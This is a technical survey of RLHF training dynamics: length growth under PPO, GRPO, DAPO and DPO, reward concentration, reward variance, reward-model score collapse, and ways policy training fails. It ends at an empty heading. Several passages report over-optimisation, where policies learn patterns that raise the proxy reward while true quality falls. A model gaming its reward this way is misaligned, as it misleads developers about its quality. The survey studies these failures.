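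Fatemi and colleagues trace the growth in response length to generalised advantage estimation. With its usual setting (λ = 0.95), a final score below the value model's prediction mostly affects about the last 20 tokens. If the score is 0.5 below the prediction, the advantages add up to about −10 however long the response is. Averaged over the response, that is −0.1 per token for 100 tokens and −0.01 for 1,000, so the longer response has the smaller loss.

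They also plot the loss against response length and take the strong correlation as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. The correlation doesn't establish this, because the loss would fall as responses lengthened whatever the cause. The growth itself is better evidence, and it must come from the update rule. However, it doesn't show that dividing by length is responsible, because this form of advantage estimation can discourage stopping on its own. Stopping brings the penalty immediately, while continuing can move it more than about 20 tokens away, where it has little effect.

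### Why the effect varies in GRPO

GRPO would learn nothing from those four problems, because every advantage is zero when all responses get the same score. When scores differ, the positive and negative advantages in a group sum to zero. For example, if one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the other 15 has an advantage of −0.26.

This weakens a claim in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that harder training problems lengthen responses because more of the answers are wrong. A larger number of wrong answers does not increase their total weight. Harder problems may lengthen responses because they take more reasoning to solve.

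Schwab's analysis shows that, after this balancing, the average update for right-or-wrong rewards is a positive multiple of the correct gradient plus a distortion that shortens correct answers and lengthens incorrect ones with equal weight. Schwab studies methods that compare responses across prompts, but for a single prompt the same algebra applies to GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. The distortion cancels out for any policy change that affects the average of 1/length equally in correct and incorrect answers. Dividing by length therefore matters most when the policy can change the two separately, for example by writing longer responses only when it has not found a solution.

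The distortion can make the policy less accurate. In one of Schwab's examples, a policy gives a wrong 100-token answer 10% of the time, a correct one-token answer 10% of the time and a correct 100-token answer the other 80% of the time. The update favours the one-token answer so strongly, mostly at the expense of the long correct answer, that the wrong answer also becomes more likely. This takes an extreme difference in length, with the long answers more than about 33 times as long as the short one in this example. In another of Schwab's simulations, the divided update lost reward at first but later overtook the undivided one.

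### Other ways of averaging

Many newer methods avoid dividing by each response's length. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) lists seven besides Dr. GRPO. DAPO, another popular variant of GRPO, averages over all the tokens in a group, so each token has the same weight whichever response it belongs to. *Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that averages over tokens separately for correct and incorrect responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set.

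To compare the three rules, suppose a group contains two correct answers of 100 and 300 tokens, each with an advantage of +1, and two incorrect answers of 200 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. The table gives the push on each token in thousandths.

| Averaging rule | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 300 tokens | Incorrect, 200 tokens | Incorrect, 1,000 tokens | Total push up and down |
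|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (GRPO) | +2.50 | +0.83 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | +0.63 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −0.63 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Balanced | +1.25 | +1.25 | −0.42 | −0.42 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Averaging over all tokens removes the advantage that GRPO gives to long incorrect answers, but the total push down is now three times the total push up, which Zeng and colleagues regard as another bias. Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance, because dividing by a constant also weights all tokens equally. In Dr. GRPO, the imbalance adds noise but does not distort the average update, which still points towards higher reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as accepting higher gradient variance in return for less bias.

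Zeng and colleagues used each rule to train two Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems. The balanced rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and problem set, by 2.1 percentage points in one and 0.3 in the other two. Neither older rule was consistently better than the other. These results concern accuracy and stability, so they don't show which rule makes responses grow most.

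In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision-language model with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Both algorithms divide by length, but responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, a variant that applies PPO's step limit to whole responses instead of single tokens.

Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that dividing by response length has little effect in GRPO, because correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. In GSPO, they argue, the step limit discards more incorrect responses than correct ones, so correct responses dominate the update, and among these the division favours short ones.

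Their remedy multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division. Average length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Removing the division thus lengthened responses, whereas Dr. GRPO had kept them from growing. The larger model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition also rose, from 76.7% to 83.6%, so at least some of the extra length probably helped. Adding a harder set of mathematics problems also made responses grow, even under ordinary GSPO.

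### Length growth in DPO

DPO still lengthens responses, even though it has no separate reward model, no advantages and no division by length. Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on their three datasets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Accuracy of DPO's implied reward | 57% | 62% | 78% |
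| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, the reward implied by the DPO policy predicted preferences only slightly better than length did.

A policy can fit a preference for longer responses by lowering its probability of stopping after each sentence. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens and the reference model stops after each one with probability 0.2, so its responses average 100 tokens. If the policy lowers this probability to 0.15, the average rises to 133. A 300-token response continues past 14 sentence endings before it stops, and a 100-token response past four. Each continuation adds log(0.85/0.80), or about 0.06, to the log-ratio from which DPO computes its implied reward. Both responses stop once, so the stopping term cancels when their rewards are compared. With β = 0.1, the ten extra continuations make the longer response's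 implied reward about 0.06 higher than the shorter one's, without any change in the content of the sentences.

Making longer responses more probable lowers the DPO loss whenever people choose the longer response more often than the policy's implied rewards predict. A modest imbalance toward longer responses in the preference pairs is enough to start the growth in length.

DPO generates no responses during training and does not divide by length, so its growth must come from fitting the preference pairs. In Fatemi and colleagues' constant-reward run, only PPO's update rule could have lengthened the responses. *Unlocking the Critic* isolates the effect of the reward by varying how it depends on length. In most PPO and GRPO runs, both the reward and the update rule may favour longer responses, so growth alone does not identify the cause.

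## Reward concentration

"Reward concentration" has no settled definition. Chen and colleagues list it among the faults of RLHF without saying what it means, and the phrase could describe any of three things:

- The reward model's whole score arrives at the last token of a response.
- A few tokens or phrases determine the score.
- The scores of different responses to the same prompt fall in a narrow band.

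Chen and colleagues come closest to defining reward concentration in an appendix, where they warn that a few tokens or patterns that disproportionately influence the reward model can dominate training. But giving the score at the end of a response and having scores fall within a narrow range also affect training, in different ways.

### A score that arrives at the last token

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) calls the reward signal very sparse because PPO adds the reward model's score only at the last token. Earlier tokens get only the KL penalty as feedback.

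The training signal extends beyond the last token because the score also enters the advantages of earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues object that the signal is too uniform. When the value model is poor, most tokens in a response get advantages with the same sign, so the update raises or lowers the probability of good and bad passages alike.

### Counting the tokens that matter

Suppose each token has a share w of the reward, and the shares add up to one. The effective number of tokens is then

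1/Σw².

If ten tokens have equal shares of the score, the effective number of tokens is 10. If one token has a share of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the effective number is about 1.2, because one token accounts for almost all of the score. Ecologists use this standard statistic to count species, and economists use it to count competing firms. It does not come from the RLHF papers, but it makes their claims about concentration easier to compare. If some tokens lower the score, the shares can be calculated from absolute values.

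The same formula applies to advantages. In a 1,000-token response, GRPO's equal advantages give an effective number of 1,000. PPO's advantages can be far more concentrated. If the value model predicts the same score throughout and the actual score differs, generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.95 shrinks the advantage by 5% for each token back from the end. The effective number is then about 39, however long the response is.

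Tokens with equal advantages can still receive very unequal updates. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) is 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gave the token. If ten tokens have equal advantages, and one had probability 0.09 while the rest had 0.99, the gradient is 0.91 for the first and 0.01 for each of the others, so the effective number is again 1.2.

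*ConfPO* (2025) found this pattern in DPO and related methods. Most tokens had very small gradients, and the few with very large gradients were tokens in which the policy had low confidence. Training only on high-confidence tokens barely improved the model or made it worse. This kind of concentration comes from the policy's own probabilities, so it isn't evidence that the reward model relies on those few tokens.

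### Preferences that show early

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that most of the preference signal is concentrated in part of a response. They truncated every response in three preference datasets to its opening, trained reward models on the truncated responses, and tested the models on RewardBench.

| Accuracy on RewardBench | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
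|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Discarding half of every response did little harm to overall accuracy and sometimes improved it, but accuracy in some categories changed a lot. With 40% of the Skywork text, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. RLHFlow's gain also came from reasoning.

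In a separate test on four UltraFeedback tasks, average accuracy was 88% with full responses and 70.5% with only the first tenth of each response. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the first tenth gave slightly more than half of the improvement over chance achieved with full responses.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. One answer opens with the right number and the other with the wrong one, so a reader can choose after one sentence. But an opening can indicate which response is better without being the reason it is better, because a response that starts well usually continues well. A reward model trained on openings can learn from that pattern. Testing what the score depends on would require attaching a bad ending to a good opening.

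Length may also explain some of the result. Qi and colleagues kept the same percentage of each response, so a response twice as long as its rival stayed twice as long, and a reward model could still use length to predict the preference. Also, 40% of a 500-token response is 200 tokens, which is more than a few early tokens.

DPO needed more of the text. Training a Llama model on full Skywork responses raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of each response worked equally well, but training on the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than the model before DPO.

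Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO policy with its reference model token by token. The KL divergence was highest at the start and fell over the response. Generating only the opening with the DPO policy and the rest with the reference model gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than blending the two models throughout. This is stronger evidence than the truncation tests because it changes which model generates the ending and then measures the reward. It still doesn't show that the ending is unimportant, since a reference model that continues a good opening may well generate a good ending.

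Other work sorts tokens by frequency instead of position. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) removed the most common tokens from responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and scored what was left with a reward model. The scores still agreed with the human labels 61.4% of the time, and the less common tokens retained substantially more of the preference than the common ones. Some concentration of this kind is expected, since words such as "the" and "of" have little bearing on quality.

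### How far attribution shows cause

Attribution methods are designed to measure each token's share directly. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's influence as the change in reward when a meaningless "null" token replaces it. Computing this exactly takes one run of the reward model per token. The paper approximates it for all tokens at once by multiplying the gradient of the reward at each token by the difference between that token's embedding and the null token's. Dividing each token's absolute influence by the sum over all tokens gives the kind of share used to calculate the effective number.

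The shares depend on the choice of null token. When Wu and colleagues used the shares to weight rewards for steps in mathematical reasoning, the resulting policies reached 53.8% accuracy with a padding token, 51.4% with an all-zero embedding and 50.3% with the end-of-turn token. Policies trained with the same reward for every token in a step reached 50.6%, so attribution with the end-of-turn token did slightly worse than no attribution. Wu and colleagues suggest that this token gives the reward model information about whether the response is complete, which a null token should not do.

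Replacing one token at a time also misses redundancy. If an answer names the right city twice and either mention is enough for full marks, replacing one of them does not change the score. Both mentions therefore get an influence of zero, even though the score depends on the city's name.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether the components that contribute most to a reward model's score also have the largest causal effect on it. The score is an exact sum of contributions from the model's layers, so each component's contribution can be read off directly. To measure causal effect, Nadaf swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and recorded how far the score moved. Over about 695 pairs per model, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. Components with large contributions were therefore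 no more likely to have large effects, perhaps because other components compensate when one changes. The test covered components, not tokens. Token attribution may do better, but it needs a similar check before a token's share of the reward is treated as its causal effect.

Editing a response and scoring it again shows how that edit affects the reward. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) does this but tests whether the edit flips the model's preference, which can miss smaller effects. Results may also not carry over from one reward model to another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses ten reward models to rank one-token responses, so there is no credit to divide among tokens. The rankings differ sharply even between models from the same developer.

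### When a few tokens should decide

Suppose two answers about paracetamol are identical except that one gives the maximum adult dose as 4 grams a day and the other as 40. A reward model should score them very differently because of that single difference, so an effective number close to one is correct here. A reward model that weighted every part of the answer equally would miss a dangerous error.

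Chen and colleagues accept reward concentration within sentences but argue that credit should be more balanced across them. Within a sentence, they argue, names, numbers and negations deserve more credit than filler words because an error in one of them can reverse the meaning.

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on a set of critical tokens. Changing any other token uses up part of the allowed KL divergence without increasing the reward, so training should focus on the critical tokens. This conclusion follows from the assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a detail such as a drug dose, but much less so for tone or organisation, where quality depends on many small choices.

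Concentration is therefore a fault only when the score depends on tokens that don't affect the response's quality. A reward model that gave a large bonus for opening with "Great question!" could have the same effective number as one whose score depended on whether the dose was correct. To tell the two apart, a developer has to change those tokens and check whether the response itself got better or worse, as with length bias.

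### Scores in a narrow band

The scores of different responses can bunch together even when every token contributes equally to them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over responses that the policy writes to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such responses. (In reward-model collapse the spread is the same for every prompt, but it need not be small.)

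Low reward variance slows learning because policy-gradient training compares the rewards of different responses. Suppose the policy chooses between two responses and writes the better one, which earns d more points of reward, with probability p. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the log odds of the better response is p(1 − p)d, and the reward variance is p(1 − p)d².

| Probability of the better response | Gap in reward | Reward variance | Gradient |
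|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00000025 | 0.00025 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In the middle row, the reward model gives the responses nearly the same reward. In the bottom row, the rewards differ clearly, but the policy almost never generates the better response, so its samples rarely include both for comparison. Two policies can therefore learn at different speeds from the same reward model.

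Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance across the training prompts, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. They show that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly. The result holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurately the reward model ranks responses, because ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards.

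Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. One reward model used for training ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had been pushed close together. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a handful of models, including one the researchers built to be accurate and slow.

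High variance is not enough either. In an experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

### Dividing by a small standard deviation

Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from each score but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, so scores of 0.950 and 0.951 produce the same advantages as 0 and 1, and small gaps between scores no longer make updates small. But dividing does not help when the better response is rare. If the policy writes it once in 1,000 attempts, about 94% of groups of 64 responses will not contain it.

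Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, also enlarges errors when the rewards are close together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.001 predicts that 50.025% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, which is practically a tie. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, it accounts for 90% of the score variance in a group of responses whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 8% in a group where that standard deviation is 1. GRPO gives both groups equal weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error, and this bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

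*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes. Suppose the chance of rain is 90%, two responses forecast 89% and 91%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. The higher forecast scores 0.022 more if it rains, and the lower one scores 0.201 more if it stays dry. Since rain is nine times as likely, these differences nearly cancel on average. After the division, the difference is the same size in both cases, so the higher forecast scores better on average and the policy drifts towards certainty.

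*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tested removing the division as a remedy, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Bradley–Terry reward model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the responses became slightly more varied. The change made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

Evidence from a recommender system is more mixed. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward is the share of people who named the recommended item, and advantages are divided by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of responses. If one response matches a single person out of 40 and the others in its group match nobody, it therefore gets the same advantage as if it had matched all 40. One run diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But a different model with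 a control on length trained normally, and there the division helped, so the paper calls the problem a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also kept training stable, because small differences within a single group are no longer magnified by that group's own small standard deviation.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the algorithms by how they treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. DAPO divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, but discards groups in which it is zero. This removes groups whose rewards are all identical but keeps those whose rewards differ only slightly, such as 0.950 and 0.951.

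Without the division, prompts whose responses have similar scores again produce small updates. That is appropriate if the responses are about equally good, but not if something has compressed the scores. For instance, using the function σ to convert scores to a range of 0 to 1 turns 5 and 7 into 0.993 and 0.999, although the original gap predicted that 88% of people would prefer the second response.

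Widening the real gaps between rewards avoids the choice between slow and noisy updates. Razin and colleagues' reward model had a reward variance of 0.63 when they trained it on pairs of the policy's own responses, and 0.31 when they used only pairs from an existing dataset. The version trained on the policy's own responses also ranked them more accurately (66.0% against 58.7%). Razin's *Understanding and Overcoming Pitfalls in Language Model Alignment* reports that supervised fine-tuning of the policy before RLHF also leaves fewer prompts with low reward variance, and that 1% of the usual fine-tuning examples gave roughly the same performance.

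## Reward collapse in the reward model's scores

A reward model can rank responses correctly even when its scores don't show how much better one is than another. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai and colleagues, 2023; workshop paper, revised October 2025) describes an extreme case, which it calls reward collapse. Late in training on rankings, the reward model gives the ranked responses to every prompt the same pattern of scores.

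"Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models" contrasts a prompt for a short story about the user's best friend with one asking for the capital of New Zealand. Stories vary gradually from poor to excellent, so their scores should spread over a continuous range. An answer about the capital is right or wrong, so its score should be high or low. After collapse, both prompts get the same set of scores. The best story still scores highest, but its lead over the next one no longer depends on how good either story is.

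The size of the gap between two responses' reward scores affects what the policy learns, so a gap that is appropriate between a right answer and a wrong one is far too large between two stories that readers like almost equally.

### Why the prompt drops out

Suppose a person ranks n responses to a prompt, and the reward model gives them scores r₁ to rₙ, from best to worst. Training maximises

the sum of U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all pairs in which i ranks above j,

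added up over all prompts. The utility U is an increasing function, so wider gaps in the right direction count for more. If U(z) = log sigmoid(z), where sigmoid is the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model, this is the usual reward-model loss with the sign reversed.

The reward model reads the prompt, so its scores could depend on it, but the objective contains only the scores and their order. A large enough network, trained for long enough, can fit the scores for each prompt without compromising on any other prompt. Maximising the total then means maximising each prompt's sum separately. Every prompt with n ranked responses poses the same problem of choosing n numbers that make the sum as large as possible. If that problem has only one solution, all these prompts get the same n scores.

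Theorem 1 in the paper makes this argument precise under three assumptions:

- **The scores are bounded**, for example between 0 and 1. Without a limit, the model could always increase the sum by widening the gaps, and there would be no maximum.
- **The utility is strongly concave.** Each extra bit of gap adds less than the one before, and the rate of decline never falls below some positive number m. This rules out a second solution.
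- **The fit is nearly perfect.** The model has to come close to the maximum on the prompts in question.

Strong concavity also means that if a prompt's sum is within ε of its maximum, the squared differences between its actual and optimal gaps add up to at most 2ε/m. For log sigmoid(z) with scores between 0 and 1, m is about 0.197. If the sum is within 0.001 of its maximum, every gap is therefore within about 0.10 of its value in the common pattern.

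Response length does not appear anywhere in the theorem. Four ranked one-word answers and four ranked essays have the same optimal scores.

### Four ranked responses

When four responses are scored between 0 and 1, the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0, because using the full range widens the gaps between scores. Only the scores of the middle two are left to determine.

With log sigmoid(z) and starting scores of 1, 1, 0, 0, lowering the second score slightly would separate it from the first, which adds to the sum at a rate of 0.50. It would also bring the second score closer to the two zeros, which subtracts at a rate of 0.27 for each, or 0.54 in total. The loss exceeds the gain, so the second score stays at 1. By symmetry, the third stays at 0.

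With log sigmoid(4z), the utility flattens out much sooner. Narrowing a gap of 1 therefore lowers the utility only slightly, and the same calculation gives a gain of 2.00 and a loss of 0.14. The second response moves down until the two rates balance, at about 0.70, and the third moves up to about 0.30.

| Utility | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| log sigmoid(z) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
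| log sigmoid(4z) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| −1/z | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |

The scores in each row do not depend on the prompt. Scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 make sense if two of the four answers about New Zealand's capital name Wellington and two name Auckland. They are wrong for four stories of steadily declining quality, because the second story ties with the best and the third ties with the worst. Switching to log sigmoid(4z) improves the scores for the stories, but it gives one of the correct answers about the capital 0.70 and one of the wrong answers 0.30.

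### The experiment

Song and colleagues tested the prediction on data for which they knew the true reward. Public preference datasets mostly have only two responses per prompt, and their labels are noisy, so they built their own dataset and defined quality as word count. They took questions from LongForm, a dataset with long answers, cut each answer to eight different lengths, and always ranked longer versions higher.

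They then assigned each question at random to one of two types. For "open-ended" questions, the eight lengths were spread almost evenly between 10 and 80 words. For "closed-ended" questions, most were close to either 30 or 60 words. A sentence added to each question indicated its type, so the reward model had the information to treat the two differently. The reward model, a DeBERTa V3, was trained on 8,192 questions and tested on 16.

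As training went on, the score patterns for the two types of question converged, and this also happened on the test questions. With a log-sigmoid utility, the top two of the eight responses ended up with nearly equal scores, as did the bottom two. The theoretical optimum for eight responses has the same shape when the utility is log sigmoid(4z), with scores of about 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. For both types of question, the utility z pushed scores towards the two ends of the range, and −1/z spread them out evenly.

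This is good evidence that the mechanism works in a real network, and not only when every score is a free variable. But the experiment used a small model on an artificial task with perfectly consistent rankings. Its use of word count is also unrelated to length bias, because length was the quality the model was supposed to reward.

### A different utility for each kind of prompt

To address reward collapse, Song and colleagues let the utility function depend on the prompt. They used −1/z for open-ended questions and z for closed-ended ones, adjusting the functions so that they also worked when the model scored a pair in the wrong order. In both training and testing, the scores then spread out for open-ended questions and clustered at the two extremes for closed-ended ones.

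Someone has to decide which prompts are open-ended, and many fall between open-ended and closed-ended. A request for legal advice, for example, has wrong answers as well as better and worse right ones. The remedy also replaces one fixed pattern of scores with two, so the scores depend on the type of prompt but still not on how far apart its responses are in quality. If a person ranks four answers to a question about New Zealand and only the top one is right, the utility z still gives the second answer a score of 1. Likewise, −1/z spaces the scores of one superb story and three dull ones almost evenly.

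Labels that record the strength of a preference deal with this more directly. Lambert describes a loss from Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, that subtracts a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores before applying the sigmoid. If annotators rate one response 5 and the other 2, the margin can be 3, so the model has to score them further apart than it would two responses rated 4 and 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale, and most developers still reduce ratings to a choice between two responses.

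Soft labels work in a similar way. They give the probability that one response is better, instead of recording only that it won. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap, which is 1.39 for a probability of 0.80 and 0.20 for a probability of 0.55. Cohere trained its reward model on soft labels, according to *Command A* (2025).

### Pairs, unbounded scores and one pass

Ordinary reward-model training differs from the theorem's setting because most developers train on pairs, leave the scores unbounded, and stop early.

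Training on pairs does not by itself prevent reward collapse. With two responses and scores between 0 and 1, the optimal scores are 1 and 0 for every prompt, which is the simplest form of collapse. Longer rankings are less common, but InstructGPT used them, and so did the reward model for Starling, an early open model. Starling's loss treats the whole ranking as one event instead of splitting it into pairs. Like the pairwise loss, it depends only on the scores and their order, so the same argument applies.

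Widening the range of allowed scores acts like a larger multiplier, because using log sigmoid(z) on scores between 0 and 4 is the same as using log sigmoid(4z) on scores between 0 and 1. At a range of 10, the optimal scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are about 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Their spacing becomes closer to exactly even as the range grows further. However wide the range, the optimal scores for that range are still the same for every prompt.

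Training pulls the scores towards the common pattern less strongly when the gaps between them are large. At a gap of 10, the curvature of log sigmoid is about 0.00005, compared with 0.197 at a gap of 1. A model can thus come extremely close to the maximum while its scores remain far from that pattern. If the scores are unbounded, there is no maximum. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how the gaps can then keep growing, which drives predicted preference probabilities towards 1, and adds a KL term to the reward model's loss to keep the optimum finite. A finite gap stops the scores from growing without limit, but it would not restore information about the prompt if it were the same for every pair.

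Early stopping probably does the most to prevent reward collapse. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for one pass through the data, because reward models overfit. When the model cannot memorise each comparison, it has to treat similar comparisons alike, and disagreement among annotators then limits the gap between the two responses' scores. If people choose the more detailed of two similar stories 73% of the time, the best single gap for such pairs is about 1. If they almost always choose the correct capital over a wrong one, the best gap is much larger. The gaps still reflect the strength of each preference because the model fits many noisy judgements together, rather than fitting each ranking separately, as collapse requires.

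Developers have a separate reason to avoid a second pass over the training data. *Command A* reports that reward models memorise their data heavily and that their performance collapses on a second pass. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives a theoretical account of this kind of overfitting. If some responses appear in very few comparisons, fitting those comparisons perfectly can produce a large loss on new ones, since a response that won its only comparison by luck gets an extreme score. Overfitting makes a model predict new preferences badly, which distinguishes it from the reward collapse Song and colleagues describe, where the model may still rank every response correctly.

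### Evidence from working reward models

Nobody appears to have reproduced the collapse in a large reward model trained in the usual way, or to have traced a failed policy run to it. Other papers that mention reward collapse often mean something else. Lee and colleagues, for example, use the term for a policy whose responses become very short and less accurate. Chen and colleagues cite four works for the instabilities they list, and do not cite Song and colleagues' paper anywhere.

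In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) provide the best recent evidence on whether scores still carry information about the prompt. They pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores and looked up their helpfulness ratings from human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Across six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtraction would have made almost no difference if every prompt had the same pattern of scores.

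These reward models therefore give different prompts different average scores, and the differences are useful. The largest fall was in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on pairs, even though a loss on pairs doesn't determine the average score for each prompt. The differences in average scores are evidence against complete collapse, but a model could still repeat the same gaps between scores around a different average for each prompt. A direct test would compare the spread of scores on open-ended and closed-ended prompts at several points in training, using responses whose quality people had rated.

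A collapsed reward model might not make a policy run fail. The pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1, so collapse need not cause the slow learning that Razin and colleagues attribute to low reward variance. The policy's own responses may also score quite differently from the ranked responses in the training data. GRPO would also hide part of the damage, since it evens out the spread of scores across prompts. But it would preserve the pattern, so with scores of 1, 1, 0, 0, training would reinforce the second-best story as strongly as the best.

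## Reward collapse during policy training

Policy training can fail even when the reward model's scores still carry information about the prompt. Researchers use "collapse" for at least four such failures. The logged reward can fall, or it can keep rising while the true reward falls (over-optimisation). The policy can also lose diversity and give nearly the same response every time, or its responses can become extremely long or short.

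### Telling the failures apart

Developers can log the proxy reward, the KL divergence from the reference model, response length and the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, so it falls as the policy becomes more predictable. The true reward is harder to track because measuring it requires human ratings or a trusted test.

| Event | Proxy reward | True reward | KL divergence | Entropy | Length |
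|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged reward falls | Falls, often suddenly | Falls | Spikes, then may shrink | Falls or jumps | Erratic |
| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Rises | Usually falls | Often grows |
| Loss of diversity | Rises or levels off | May hold steady | Rises | Falls | May not change |
| Responses become very long | Rises if the reward favours length | Stalls or falls | Rises | Varies | Nears the limit |
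| Responses become very short | May rise at first | Falls, sometimes later than length | Rises | Usually falls | Drops to a fraction |

The two reward entries for over-optimisation define it. Most of the other entries are typical patterns, and one project can go through several of these failures.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained in five rounds with rewards based on rubrics. The average reward rose from 0.24 in the first round to 0.66 in the fourth, but after the second round scores on outside tests fell as the reward rose. In the fifth round, a single huge update at step 20 moved the policy far from its starting point for that round. The KL loss peaked at 0.74, about nine times the previous round's maximum, and the average reward dropped to 0.19. The KL penalty then pulled the policy back towards that starting point,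 but the policy learned nothing useful. The fifth round ended with the lowest KL loss of all five, so a developer who checked only the final KL would have judged it the safest.

The reward curve can be misleading. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that neither the reward nor the training loss showed whether PPO was working, because policies learned patterns that earned abnormally high scores. KL divergence, response length and perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) were more informative. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training with checkable rewards, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

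A drop in response length can be an early sign that accuracy will fall. In an experiment from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a policy trained on a single bad example that rewarded answers given without working. Average response length fell from 510.7 to 45.7 tokens in 58 steps, mostly in the first 20, and accuracy on mathematics tests dropped only afterwards.

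A policy can lose diversity even when the reward has no flaws. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to cause this. Suppose a policy produces three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The gradient of the average reward is 0.12 for the first response's logit and 0.04 for the second's, so the ratio of their probabilities rises above three to one even though they are equally good. If the reference model has the same three-to-one ratio, the exact optimum under a KL penalty would preserve it, but a run can drift far from that ratio before reaching the optimum.

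### Over-optimisation from 2022 to 2026

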